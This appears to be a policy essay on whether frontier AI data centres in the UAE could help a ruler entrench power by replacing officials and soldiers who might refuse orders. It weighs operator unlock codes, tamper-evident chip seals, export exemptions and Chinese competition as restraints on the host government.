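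Military officers can refuse orders even in a country without separation of powers. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, would not lead it into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The party expelled and imprisoned him, and other commanders took the troops in. His refusal did not stop the operation, but China's leaders could not know in advance how many officers would refuse.

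Rulers have long tried to reduce this dependence. In 2011, the New York Times published company documents describing a battalion of 800 foreign soldiers being formed for the UAE. The documents included suppressing internal revolts among its possible tasks. Foreign soldiers still want pay and can change sides. Military robots would avoid both problems if developers could build them to obey only the ruler and he could be sure that they would.

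AI may replace officials sooner. Abu Dhabi plans to run its government largely with AI by 2027, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the first gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi investment bodies agreed in November to work with OpenAI on using AI in public administration. These projects would leave fewer people able to object to an illegal or cruel order, even though they look like ordinary attempts to make government more efficient.

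A ruler who wants capable AI for these reasons could simply buy it. A key would let him stop any general, minister or relative from training a system under their own control. Judging by Svolik's figures, he has good reason to fear these people. A key would therefore strengthen an established ruler mainly against his own allies, and the country would lose one of the few ways such rulers fall from power.

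A leader like Orbán could gain more. He had captured many regulators but could still lose an election. AI systems that helped him stay in office, or carry out a self-coup if he lost, would free him from the most important limit he still faced.

### What could restrain the host from inside the arrangement

If no domestic body can restrain a host government, the foreign companies and governments that supply it might. An operator such as OpenAI could keep its best models out of the country, or send codes that unlock them for only a few hours at a time. If soldiers entered the data center, the operator would stop sending codes and the models would become unreadable. The host government would still have the chips, and could use them to run models that anyone can download or to train its own. These measures also work only if the operator is willing to act against a government that is its landlord,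 customer and possible investor.

A supplier's government could stop further shipments. The United States will have an opportunity to renegotiate in April 2027, when G42's exemption expires. But it cannot recall installed chips, which remain useful for years, and the first 200 megawatts of capacity could complete a frontier training run in three weeks. The threat of stopping shipments works best on a host country that wants to keep buying newer chips, as the UAE clearly does.

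A lock on the chips would act faster, but no working version exists. Ansari argues that a state with enough time and laboratories could probably defeat any lock, so against a national government, designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. Washington would learn from a broken seal that the host had taken over the machines, but the seal would not switch them off.

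Spreading the capacity over several sites would still leave every site dependent on the host government for power and permits. After Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, Emirati officials began to redesign the campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, according to Reuters. The National reports that each site would need its own grid connection, and that splitting clusters can slow large training runs. The new layout would make the system harder for Iran to destroy. Air defences and tunnels would also make a seized site harder for anyone else to disable.

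Spreading capacity over several countries would restrain the host more, but the amount in each country would have to be small. A site with about 11 megawatts of H100s could complete 10^26 operations in a year, so even a twentieth of the first 200 megawatts would almost be enough to do the same.

### Moving a refused run to Abu Dhabi

If an American licensing law covered only data centres on American soil, a company refused permission for a training run there could move the run to the UAE. Any of the eight exempt companies could bring in the chips without an export licence. The Emirati government would then hold the only veto and might ask for access to the finished model in return for its consent.

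Congress could prevent this by applying the law to American developers wherever they train. The Commerce Department could also withdraw a company's exemption if it trained a model abroad that it could not train at home. Neither measure would cover a model that the Emirati government trained for itself with the chips it can now import freely.

### Whether companies should build there at all

In July 2025, WIRED published a message from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to his staff. He wrote that Anthropic opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use control over such an important part of the AI supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies. He also wrote that the company would seek investment from the Gulf, and admitted that this might benefit dictators. He distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it physical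 control of the machines.

Supporters of the campus reply that if American companies refuse a host country, it will buy from China instead. The Emirati ambassador in Washington says his country is "not hedging" between suppliers, but that could change. The Chinese technology company Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai in October 2025, according to Al Bayan. The Cairo Review says that sudden American restrictions, such as the order against Fable 5, make Chinese models more attractive abroad, because nobody in Washington can switch off a model that a government has downloaded. If the UAE did turn to China, the United States would lose its influence over the chips, and American operators would no longer be there to notice misuse.

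This reply is stronger for models than for chips. Any government can already download a good Chinese model. Replacing more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips is much harder, because China does not make enough advanced chips for itself. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for Chinese customers. Huawei's output has probably grown since, so refusal may work for only a few years.

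Companies therefore have a good case for serving Gulf customers from local data centres, but a weak one for placing their largest training clusters there. Keeping those clusters elsewhere means giving up cheap power and fast construction, and it would not be enough to keep frontier training out of the ruler's reach, because chips that serve customers can also train models. Companies would also have to limit how many chips they installed in the Gulf, and Washington would have to stop exempting the host government's own agencies.
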